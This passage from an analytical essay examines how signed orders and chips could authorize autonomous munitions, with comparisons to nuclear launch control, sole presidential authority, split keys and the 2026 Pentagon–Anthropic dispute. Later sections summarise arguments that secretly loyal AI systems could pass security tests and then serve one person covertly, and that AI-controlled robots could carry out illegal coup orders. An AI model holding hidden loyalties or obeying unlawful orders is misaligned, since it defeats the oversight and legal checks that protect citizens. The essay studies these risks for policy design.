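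The remedy is to include a fingerprint of the software in the order, so that any change to the software voids the order and someone must sign a new one. Wu and colleagues' permission likewise becomes void when the policy version changes, and under AULA an unauthorized update is grounds for revocation. However, an urgent repair on the morning of an attack would leave all 40 munitions locked until the key holder signed again. That delay seems acceptable for a change to the model that identifies targets, but less so for, say, a fix to the battery software, so designers could give each its own fingerprint.

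But updates can also change the lock. A maintenance depot that can install a new public key in the chip can sign its own orders. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for finding every combination of separately controlled parties that could cause an action, including through updates, recovery procedures and emergency overrides. In one security protocol the paper analyzes, the ordinary route needed five parties, but a route that replaced the certificates (the files that tell a device which keys to trust) needed only three.

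A government that requires two signatures for an attack should require at least two for a new key or a change to the chip's rules. It could instead make the rules permanent at the factory, but then it could not correct a mistake or replace a stolen key without replacing the chip. Most governments would probably want to keep the ability to make changes, and whoever controls that ability should count as a key holder.

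### Authorized is not the same as lawful

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A signature does not ensure that an attack meets these requirements, because a key holder can sign an unlawful order and a munition can misidentify a target under a lawful one. Chepuri and Srivastava note more generally that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written. Blycha and colleagues leave the judgments about civilians to the commander and the legal officer.

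The chip can do little to check the AI model's identification of targets. It can take its own readings of time and position, but it has to rely on the model to identify a radar. If the model mistakes something else for a radar, the chip will approve the attack. A second recognition system from a different manufacturer would catch some errors, but two systems trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes.

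Oktenli also points out that a series of individually permitted steps can add up to serious harm. Twelve attacks on twelve radars might all satisfy the order, but if six of the radars stood around a hospital, the combined damage could be far worse than any single attack would suggest. Checking each request separately would miss this. The order could set a minimum distance between attacks or limit the number in any one place, but only if the planners foresaw the problem.

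A PAL also does not test whether a president's order is lawful, and few people would consider this a reason to remove it. The lock on a munition would still limit attacks to a place, time and number that an identifiable person had approved. If the chip also kept a signed record of each request and decision, investigators could find out afterward who had authorized an attack and what the model had sent to the chip. Most munitions that attack would destroy their chips, so they would have to transmit the record by radio before the dive.

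## Authorizing weapons that fire often and lose contact

Nobody has ever had to send a nuclear unlock code in a war. A president who ordered the use of nuclear weapons would make that decision once or a few times, and the codes would go out with the order. Signed authorizations for autonomous weapons would have to work for weapons that could attack hundreds of times an hour, on the orders of fairly junior officers, while the enemy jams their radio links.

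### From the single attack to the mission

If a force makes 500 attacks in an hour and a person reviews each one for 30 seconds, the reviews take 250 minutes of work. Five reviewers could do this and would be busy 83 percent of the time. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, it takes three to six people to hit one target in Ukraine with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video. If each crew made one attack in the hour, 500 attacks would occupy 1,500 to 3,000 people, so even fifty reviewers would be a small addition.

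But attacks come in bursts. If 100 requests arrive in the same minute, they require 50 minutes of work, which takes five reviewers ten minutes. A truck moving at 50 km/h travels more than 8 km in that time. A commander can add reviewers, but most of them would have nothing to do between bursts. Reviewers who approve nearly every request may also stop looking carefully.

Jamming is a bigger problem than workload. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, most of which crash or drift off course without it. Reviewing each attack requires a working link when the munition finds a target. If the link works 40 percent of the time and the munition cannot wait, only 200 of the 500 requests get through, however many reviewers are on duty. A force that expects jamming therefore has a strong reason to authorize a whole mission before launch.

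Each step away from reviewing single attacks gives up some control:

| Level of authorization | What a person approves | What nobody checks afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Single attack | This object, now | Changes in the last seconds before impact |
| Chosen targets | Particular objects, such as one column of tanks | Whether civilians have arrived since |
| Mission | A class of targets in one area, for a few hours, up to a limit | Whether each object really belongs to the class |
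| Standing permission | A class of targets over a wide area, until someone cancels it | Whether there is still a reason to attack |

The largest step is from authorizing chosen targets to authorizing a mission, because the AI model then decides what to hit. Suppose the model is wrong about 2 percent of its 500 targets, and a reviewer would catch four out of five of those mistakes. If the reviewer checks every attack, two of the ten wrong attacks go ahead, compared with all ten under a mission order.

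A different drawback of a standing permission is that nobody has to reconsider it unless something goes wrong. A key holder signing a six-hour order has to think about the current battle.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition programmed to attack any air-defense radar inside a rectangular area is therefore an autonomous weapon.

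The directive allows both kinds, provided they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." The directive does not use those words, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the previous version didn't either. A commander who signs a mission order for a class of targets may well meet the directive's standard without seeing any of the targets.

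The rule about limits requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Losing contact does not by itself trigger this rule. A munition that has lost its link can attack and still comply with the directive if it is inside its rectangle and time window. The directive names jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure, but it has no separate rule for a lost link. It also says that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets." Designers face the always/never dilemma, because they have to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

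Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two are civilian under secretaries, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They approve types of weapons but not individual missions. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

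In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Probably nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. In August 2023, an official said the process had started.

The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to what could happen if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. A coded lock could provide some of that protection, but the directive does not require one, and a sealed case and an encrypted radio might also satisfy the requirement. The directive also calls for clear procedures by which trained operators can activate the weapon's functions, but it does not require the weapon to check that anyone ordered them to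 do so. An officer acting without orders could therefore start a weapon that met every technical requirement.

The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update might compress testing or curtail human judgment. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated revision as a proposal and used the existing review as its main example. The January 2023 version was therefore probably still in force in late 2026.

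In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the requirement for human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require a way for people to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. These requirements are stricter than the directive in places, but they don't include a coded lock. The bill was still open to changes in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails.

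### When the link fails

Since the directive leaves the matter open, someone has to decide in advance what a munition does when it loses contact.

A munition that loses contact could stop attacking. This would prevent attacks that headquarters cannot call off, but an enemy with a good jammer could disarm the whole force. Lemnitzer had the same fear about nuclear locks in 1962. Alternatively, the munition could continue under its last order. Jamming the link would then achieve much less, but headquarters could not stop the munition if a ceasefire began or friendly troops moved into the rectangle.

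A compromise is to let permission last for a fixed time after the last contact. While the link works, headquarters keeps renewing the permission, and when the link fails the clock starts. Suppose, to take invented figures, that outages last 20 minutes on average and that an outage is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The chance that an outage outlasts a permission of T minutes is then

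e^(−T/20).

| Permission lasts after last contact | Outages that lock the munition | Longest it could keep attacking after a recall it cannot hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100 percent | 0 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 61 percent | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 22 percent | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 percent | 60 minutes |
| 6 hours | Almost none | 6 hours |

On these numbers, a one-hour permission is almost as good for readiness as a six-hour one and much better for control. But the calculation treats outages as random. An enemy who learned that the permission lasted an hour would try to jam communications for just over an hour, and a commander who suspected this would ask for a two-hour permission.

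The munition could also lose its permission to attack but keep its other functions. Burak Oktenli, who wanted the authorization check outside the AI model, develops this option in a second essay for the Modern War Institute. He calls it a "degraded-mode floor," which planners would design before the mission. In this mode, a munition might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a designated area. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them, but it would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

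The floor is the best default for most offensive weapons, because little is lost if contact returns soon. It suits a ship's missile defenses badly, because a gun that only tracks an incoming missile until permission arrives doesn't protect the ship.

### Shrink at once, return slowly

Oktenli's essay is mainly about what happens when conditions then improve. He imagines a loitering munition that has lost its datalink and reliable satellite navigation and has correctly given up its permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, a brief improvement makes the weapon dangerous again. When readings hover around the threshold, the munition repeatedly gains and loses permission, which he calls "permission flapping."

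Engineers solved a similar problem in thermostats. A heater set to exactly 20 degrees would switch on and off constantly, so a thermostat might turn it on at 19 and off at 21. Oktenli wants a similar gap between the conditions for reducing a weapon's permission and those for restoring it. Permission would shrink immediately when a required condition fails, and return only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

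The benefit can be large. Suppose that under jamming a munition takes one reading a second, and that each reading has a 10 percent chance of looking clean when it isn't. If one clean reading restores permission, the chance of a false recovery within 30 seconds is

1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent.

If the munition needs five clean readings in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000, assuming that bad readings are independent. Requiring repeated readings protects against noise, but an enemy sending false position signals can make five readings look clean as easily as one. To guard against this deception, the munition needs a second source that the enemy doesn't control, such as map matching.

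Oktenli adds that a recovered permission should be tied to the evidence behind it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the version of the AI model changes before the munition attacks, the munition should have to qualify for the permission again. Testers should also plot the permission over time during a simulated electronic attack, to see whether it shrinks when it should and whether pulses of interference can restore it too early. He would not set one recovery time for every weapon, since a short-range defensive system under massed attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

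He raises the objection that if jamming narrows what a weapon may do, the enemy will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He answers that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority when it can't see properly "simply converts uncertainty into permission." The degraded-mode floor would at least keep the weapon useful.

This is a good answer to the claim that permissions should never shrink, but a weaker one to the complaint about sanctuary, because a munition that can watch an enemy radar but not attack it leaves the radar working. Slow recovery also lets the jammer transmit less. If the munition needs ten seconds without interference to recover, a one-second pulse every ten seconds will keep it locked indefinitely. Oktenli himself notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

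Making fewer attacks depend on signals the enemy can jam would shrink the sanctuary. A munition that homes in on a radar's own transmissions can identify it without a datalink, and the radar's crew can hide only by switching it off, which often achieves the attacker's aim. A munition that has to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one needs more outside help. For targets like that, avoiding blind attacks means leaving the enemy some sanctuary, which seems justified unless delay would kill more people than mistaken attacks would.

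### When advance permission is defensible

Mission orders are a form of pre-delegation, because someone gives permission before knowing exactly when or how a weapon will use it. In the 2017 book chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, and the cybersecurity specialist Kenneth Geers compared pre-delegation in nuclear and cyber operations. The title comes from Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. Feaver and Geers trace nuclear pre-delegation to the speed of an attack, the possibility of surprise, and the small number of people trained to respond, and they find the same pressures in cyber defense.

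They see several advantages in it. An enemy cannot disarm the country by killing the president or cutting his communications. The commander's action is legal because it follows instructions the president gave, and the president can make those instructions as narrow as he likes. It also costs almost nothing, while communications that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive.

Pre-delegation has to work when nobody can reach the president. Its disadvantage is that the commander must therefore have everything he needs to give an order that looks genuine to the people below him, including any unlock code. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation favors "always" over both "never" and civilian control, and is tolerable only if commanders keep strictly to its terms.

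Eisenhower's instructions allowed commanders to retaliate but not to strike first. There is reason to doubt that all of them would have obeyed. In 1957, Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command until that year, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the situation that arises. By 1968, one plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. An officer who followed it might have destroyed a country that had done nothing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could be against only one of the two countries and a conventional attack would not trigger a nuclear response.

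Feaver and Geers think the case for nuclear pre-delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed antiaircraft missiles. These must be fired quickly to be useful, and firing one by mistake over North America, though terrible, would put less pressure on the other side to escalate than a bomb exploding on its own territory would. Eisenhower still accepted the policy reluctantly and worried about allies whose land these weapons would threaten.

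Cyber operations, like autonomous weapons, require someone to act more often than nuclear weapons do. The United States has always prepared for nuclear war without fighting one, while its networks are under some form of attack almost all the time. Feaver and Geers do not expect the always/never dilemma to apply to cyber weapons as it does to nuclear ones, because cyber weapons pose no comparable immediate threat. Permission given in advance to block hostile traffic is easy to defend, because an administrator can usually unblock a harmless computer an hour after it was blocked by mistake.

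Autonomous weapons may fire as often as cyber operations occur, and nobody can undo the harm they cause. Advance permission is easiest to justify when a decision would come too late, the targets are objects, the area contains few civilians, and the permission expires automatically. Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship in the open sea meets all four conditions, and the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons follows roughly the same reasoning. Hunting vehicles near a town for three days meets perhaps one. If the vehicles will still be there in an hour, jamming is an inconvenience and does not justify giving up the review.

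The nuclear precedent also relied on human judgment, which makes it less reassuring as a model for autonomous weapons. Eisenhower gave advance permission to a few senior commanders, who would have had to judge for themselves whether the conditions had arisen. Because a munition compares a sensor reading with a list, anyone who signs a mission order should write narrower conditions than they would give an experienced officer. The munition won't detect a problem that the order didn't mention.

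### A lock that is always open

Broad orders will be tempting even where they are hard to justify. When a narrow order makes a munition miss a target, the unit knows the same day and may lose people because of it, while a wrongful attack under a broad order may happen months later and never be discovered. Because nobody has a similar reason to ask for narrower orders, officers who make reasonable requests after each missed target will gradually get a longer window, a larger area and more classes of target.

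The order for 40 munitions described earlier covered 60 square kilometers for six hours, or 360 square-kilometer-hours. An order for 600 square kilometers and three days covers 43,200, or 120 times as much. If the munitions would have encountered 300 civilian trucks under the first order, they would encounter about 36,000 under the second, assuming similar traffic and enough munitions to cover the area throughout. An AI model that mislabels one truck in 1,000 would then make about 36 mistakes instead of 0.3. The cap of 12 releases would prevent most of these mistakes from becoming attacks, but a unit that needs a three-day order will probably need a higher cap too.

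The signature would remain valid and the chip would check every request, just as the lock's designers intended, but the order would cover almost everything the unit tried to do.

Frequent software updates add to the pressure for broader orders. Wood and Hamilton note that AI models in the field benefit from retraining on current data, and that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. If each order names an exact software version, a unit that updates its munitions every day needs a new signature every day. Its staff will soon ask for an order that covers any approved version, and the key holder will no longer know which version he is authorizing.

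A unit could also automate the signing of orders. CSIS expects that software that assigns targets to large numbers of drones will start selecting and engaging targets without an operator, and argues that the directive should treat such software as a weapon system. If staff gave this software a signing key to save time, every munition would receive a narrow, current and valid order that no person had read. CSIS's proposal would at least subject the software to the senior review.

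The Pentagon is moving quickly to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the services' scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary of defense can delegate his existing authorities. This does not show that anyone means to weaken controls over individual missions, but the Pentagon will judge the new command partly by how fast it fields weapons, and its officers will have little reason to welcome a key holder who often refuses.

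Nuclear forces gave in to similar pressure with far fewer weapons. Their procedures left the locks open whenever the weapons were ready for use, so nobody had to break a lock. This was true of the B-1's bombs and, until 1977, of the Minuteman, whether or not its launch code was really set to eight zeros.

An open lock would still give some protection against theft and leave a record of who had signed, but it would hardly restrain the unit.

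Inspectors could detect the problem by measuring what share of the time each munition is unlocked, how much area and how many target classes its orders cover, and how often the key holder narrows or refuses a request. Counting rejected signatures would not help, because a unit with very broad orders would have none. A munition with one six-hour order a day is unlocked 25 percent of the time, while one with three-day orders that the unit renews on schedule is unlocked all the time. Designers could also make the chip reject any order longer than, say, 12 hours, though a busy key holder could still sign the same order twice a day without reading it.

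## Whom a lock restrains and whom it strengthens

A permissive action link (PAL) restrains the custodians, pilots and missile crews who wait for the code, but not the person who decides whether they receive it. That key holder weakens the lock if he signs broad orders without reading them, but he doesn't have to weaken it to misuse the weapons, because it already opens for him.

The locks on American nuclear weapons strengthen the president, because they keep officers from using the weapons without his authority. He still can't act alone, since officers have to send his order and crews have to turn their keys. An autonomous weapon has no crew, so a valid signature might be all it needs to attack.

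### The president's sole authority

A president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. This power, known as sole authority, comes largely from policy tradition, supported by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

The tradition of presidential control is almost as old as the bomb. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle finds that Truman did not start the process that produced the order, and suggests that he took control of nuclear use that August because he had been excluded from much of the planning. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and a Pentagon report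 to Congress reaffirmed this in 2024. In December 1962, six months after signing NSAM 160, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, but that "history had given him this power," according to the American record of the conversation.

Defenders of sole authority usually cite speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that time. Detecting the attack and carrying out an order would take up much of that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The missiles would probably arrive before Congress could vote on a response.

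But the same rule applies when nobody is attacking and the president wants to use nuclear weapons first. Peter Feaver urged a Senate committee in 2017 to distinguish between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. In the second case there is no incoming missile, so the need for speed is a much weaker argument for the rule.

### Who could still refuse

If a president called a command center without warning and ordered a strike, the officers would have time to question him. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle what he would have asked: whether the circumstances were extreme, whether vital national interests were at stake, and why anyone was discussing nuclear weapons at all. He thought the officer who took the call should first ask for more information rather than refuse outright. The command center would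 probably bring in senior officials and lawyers. If the order was still unlawful, the officers would have a legal duty to refuse it.

Officers lower in the chain of command have less opportunity to refuse. The command center can turn the president's decision into a launch message in about a minute. An underground missile crew can check that the message is genuine but doesn't know why the president ordered the launch, so it has no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. Even if a crew refused, the launch might go ahead, because two of the five crews in a squadron can launch the missiles without the six officers in the other three.

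The human check therefore depends on a few senior officers, and it is hard to know how well it would work. Kehler considered it implausible that they would carry out an illegal order, but admitted it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. An officer who refuses an order that turns out to have been lawful can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or death in wartime.

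War makes refusal harder still, because more strikes become arguably lawful. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, thought a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would have that effect. He was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day, but he saw much less protection against "the president being erratic in a war."

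Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or to the secretary of state if Nixon gave a launch order. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if they received one. Neither instruction would have required anyone to disobey the president. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command.

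An informal check like Milley's restrains the president by weakening civilian control of the military, though many people would be glad that someone was watching. Milley was a general who gave himself a part in an elected president's decision. Kennedy's advisers had wanted locks partly because they feared that officers would put their own judgment ahead of the president's.

### Proposals for a second approval

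In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Members of Congress and outside experts have proposed several ways to limit it:

| Proposal | Who else would have to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu) | Congress would have to approve the strike | Before a nuclear first strike |
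| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (Representative Scott Peters) | The secretary of defense would have to certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal | Before a nuclear first strike |
| Proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman | The secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal | Except under enemy attack |
| House bill 8902 | The secretary of defense would have to notify Congress | Before nuclear use without a declaration of war |

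Critics object first that requiring a second approval could leave the country unable to respond. The other official might be dead, out of reach or opposed, and an enemy who expected confusion might be less afraid to attack. This is a strong argument against requiring two people to approve retaliation, but a much weaker one against these proposals, which mostly deal with first use. Some cases would still be disputed, such as whether an attack that seems about to begin counts as an attack.

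Congress might also lack the constitutional power to give anyone a veto over how the president, as commander-in-chief, uses weapons in a war already under way. In 2017 the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* called the question of Congress's power to limit launches unresolved. Knight-Boyle adds that a veto by the secretary of defense would let an unelected official block an elected president.

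The secretary might also be too weak a check. The president appoints him and can dismiss him, so he may approve whatever the president wants. He is unlikely to be both a threat to democracy and too compliant, but he could be either, depending on who held the job. Congress avoids both problems because voters elect its members and the president can't fire them, but it is the slowest of the candidates.

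Other reformers want to give the president more time to decide, instead of a partner in the decision. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina, an arms control specialist, would take land-based missiles off alert so that nobody could launch them within minutes on a false warning. Weaver replied that the Minuteman's guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails to restart. He also feared that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert.

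Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove its risks. This conclusion seems too pessimistic about first use. When there is no attack to answer, an hour's delay would do little harm, and the president would lose only the power to start a nuclear war without persuading anyone.

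### Weapons that need no persuading

Unlike a soldier, the chip in the invented example of 40 munitions can't refuse an unlawful order, because it checks only whether an attack fits a signed order. If the key holder signed an order to attack cars outside the parliament building, the attack would pass this check.

A leader who wants soldiers to attack their own parliament has to persuade enough of them, and any of them might warn someone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, which gives those people some power. If machines could do all their work and obeyed one person, that person would not need anyone else's support.

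In Forethought's military example, tension rises between two powers, and one of them quickly buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would therefore carry out illegal orders. The leader might not need many of them to stage a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

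Forethought says that the dangers it describes depend on AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, including machines that can fully replace human soldiers. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no country has replaced its army with robots. Forethought also expects pressure to make military AI follow the law. The argument is still useful now because the danger comes from machines doing exactly what the person in charge tells them to do, and doesn't require the AI to malfunction or rebel.

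Forethought also worries about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass security tests and later serve someone in secret. A lock outside the AI model would help, since the model would still need a valid signature before it could attack. It would help less if another secretly loyal model had designed the lock or had a signing key, and no lock helps if the would-be dictator holds the key.

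Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy these systems from several suppliers. Locks could help enforce the limit on individual control if different units accepted different keys, so that one person's signature would activate only a small part of the force. That part would have to be smaller if fewer soldiers were left to oppose the machines.

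But a president legally commands the whole force. Today he does so through many people, any of whom may object, and Forethought's rule is meant to preserve some of that check. One compromise would let the military chain of command authorize attacks abroad but require an outside signature for any order covering an area inside the country. The chip already compares its position with the order, so it could enforce this too, as long as nobody falsified its navigation data.

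Developers could also train the AI model itself to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. Such a model might refuse more readily than a human officer, who has a career to lose. But somebody has to decide what it will refuse, and that gives considerable power to the company that trains it.

### Splitting the key

A government can avoid depending on one key holder by requiring signatures from several. Suppose that each of three people is reachable 90 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance of misusing a key over some period, independently of the other two.

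If all three must sign, the chance of reaching them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. If any two are enough, the chance is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2 percent.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two holders can be reachable, and the second covers the case where all three are. Putting 1 percent into the same formulas gives the chance that enough holders misuse their keys.

| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that enough holders misuse their keys |
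|---|---|---|
| One holder, one key | 90 percent | 1 percent |
| All three | 72.9 percent | One in a million |
| Any two of three | 97.2 percent | About 0.03 percent |
| Any one of three | 99.9 percent | About 3 percent |

Compared with a single key, requiring any two of three signatures makes it easier to get a proper order signed and about 33 times harder to get an improper one signed. Few measures improve both sides of the always/never dilemma. Requiring all three signatures is far safer against misuse but would block more than a quarter of proper orders.

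These results depend on the holders acting independently, which they would not do if one leader appointed all three. Suppose the holders would never misuse the keys on their own, but there is a 1 percent chance that the leader will tell them to. If each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the risk of misuse is about 0.97 percent when any two of the three holders are enough. When all three are required, it is about 0.73 percent, which is more than 7,000 times the figure in the table and not much lower than the 0.9 percent risk with a single holder.

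If the appointees were braver and each had only a 50 percent chance of obeying, the risk with all three would fall to about 0.13 percent. But if the leader could dismiss those who refused and replace each of them once, the risk would rise to about 0.42 percent. Nixon did something similar in 1973, when the two most senior officials at the Justice Department refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him and the third-ranking official agreed.

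The availability figures also assume that key holders become unavailable independently of one another. If all three work in the capital and rely on the same communications, a single failure could cut off all of them. If they share one link that works 90 percent of the time, no arrangement can be available more often than that. Key holders should work in different places and use different links, so that one failure is less likely to cut off all of them. No one person should be able to appoint or remove enough key holders to make up the required number.

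### Who could hold the other keys

Civilian officials in the Pentagon are the most practical key holders for everyday missions. They can learn what an operation involves, work in shifts, and answer to an elected president. Giving them the key would restrain a colonel who wanted to exceed his orders, but it would do little to restrain the president or the secretary of defense, who could replace them.

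Members of Congress have their own voters, so they are much more independent. But they can't review mission orders that arrive many times a day, and a majority from the president's party might approve anything he asked for. Congress would be better suited to decisions that come up rarely. For example, a small bipartisan group could hold the outside key for attacks inside the country, or Congress could be required to reauthorize a class of autonomous weapons each year. Neither would face the time pressure that makes a vote impossible during a nuclear attack.

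Federal judges serve for life, and the president can't dismiss them. They already approve search warrants at short notice, so speed alone does not rule them out. But they know little about military operations and are often reluctant to interfere. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a Pentagon decision about an AI supplier. It was unwilling to take on "judicial management" of how the military obtained vital AI technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges who are reluctant to interfere with a purchase would probably be even less willing to approve an attack.

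Allies have shared control of the Thor and Jupiter missiles under a two-key system. An American president can't dismiss an ally's defense minister, and an ally has good reason to care about weapons based on its own soil. But an ally might withhold its signature when the United States badly needed to act, and it would be an odd choice to protect American democracy. Kennedy wanted locks partly to restrain allies, and he did not propose giving them a veto over weapons for American forces.

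The remaining candidates are the companies that supply the AI. In 2026 one of them refused to give up limits on how the American military could use its models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed and quotes many of the original statements.

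On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints," according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he called their concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

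Hegseth also told them that if they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

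Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. His argument was partly about reliability. He had told the Pentagon in earlier emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare safely, given how serious a mistake could be. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

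The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

The Pentagon issued the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under one of the laws. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose another AI supplier.

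On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering any risk that someone might manipulate a product to deny its function. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," they wrote. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, so the law did not cover a company that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

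On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

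### Did Anthropic have a key?

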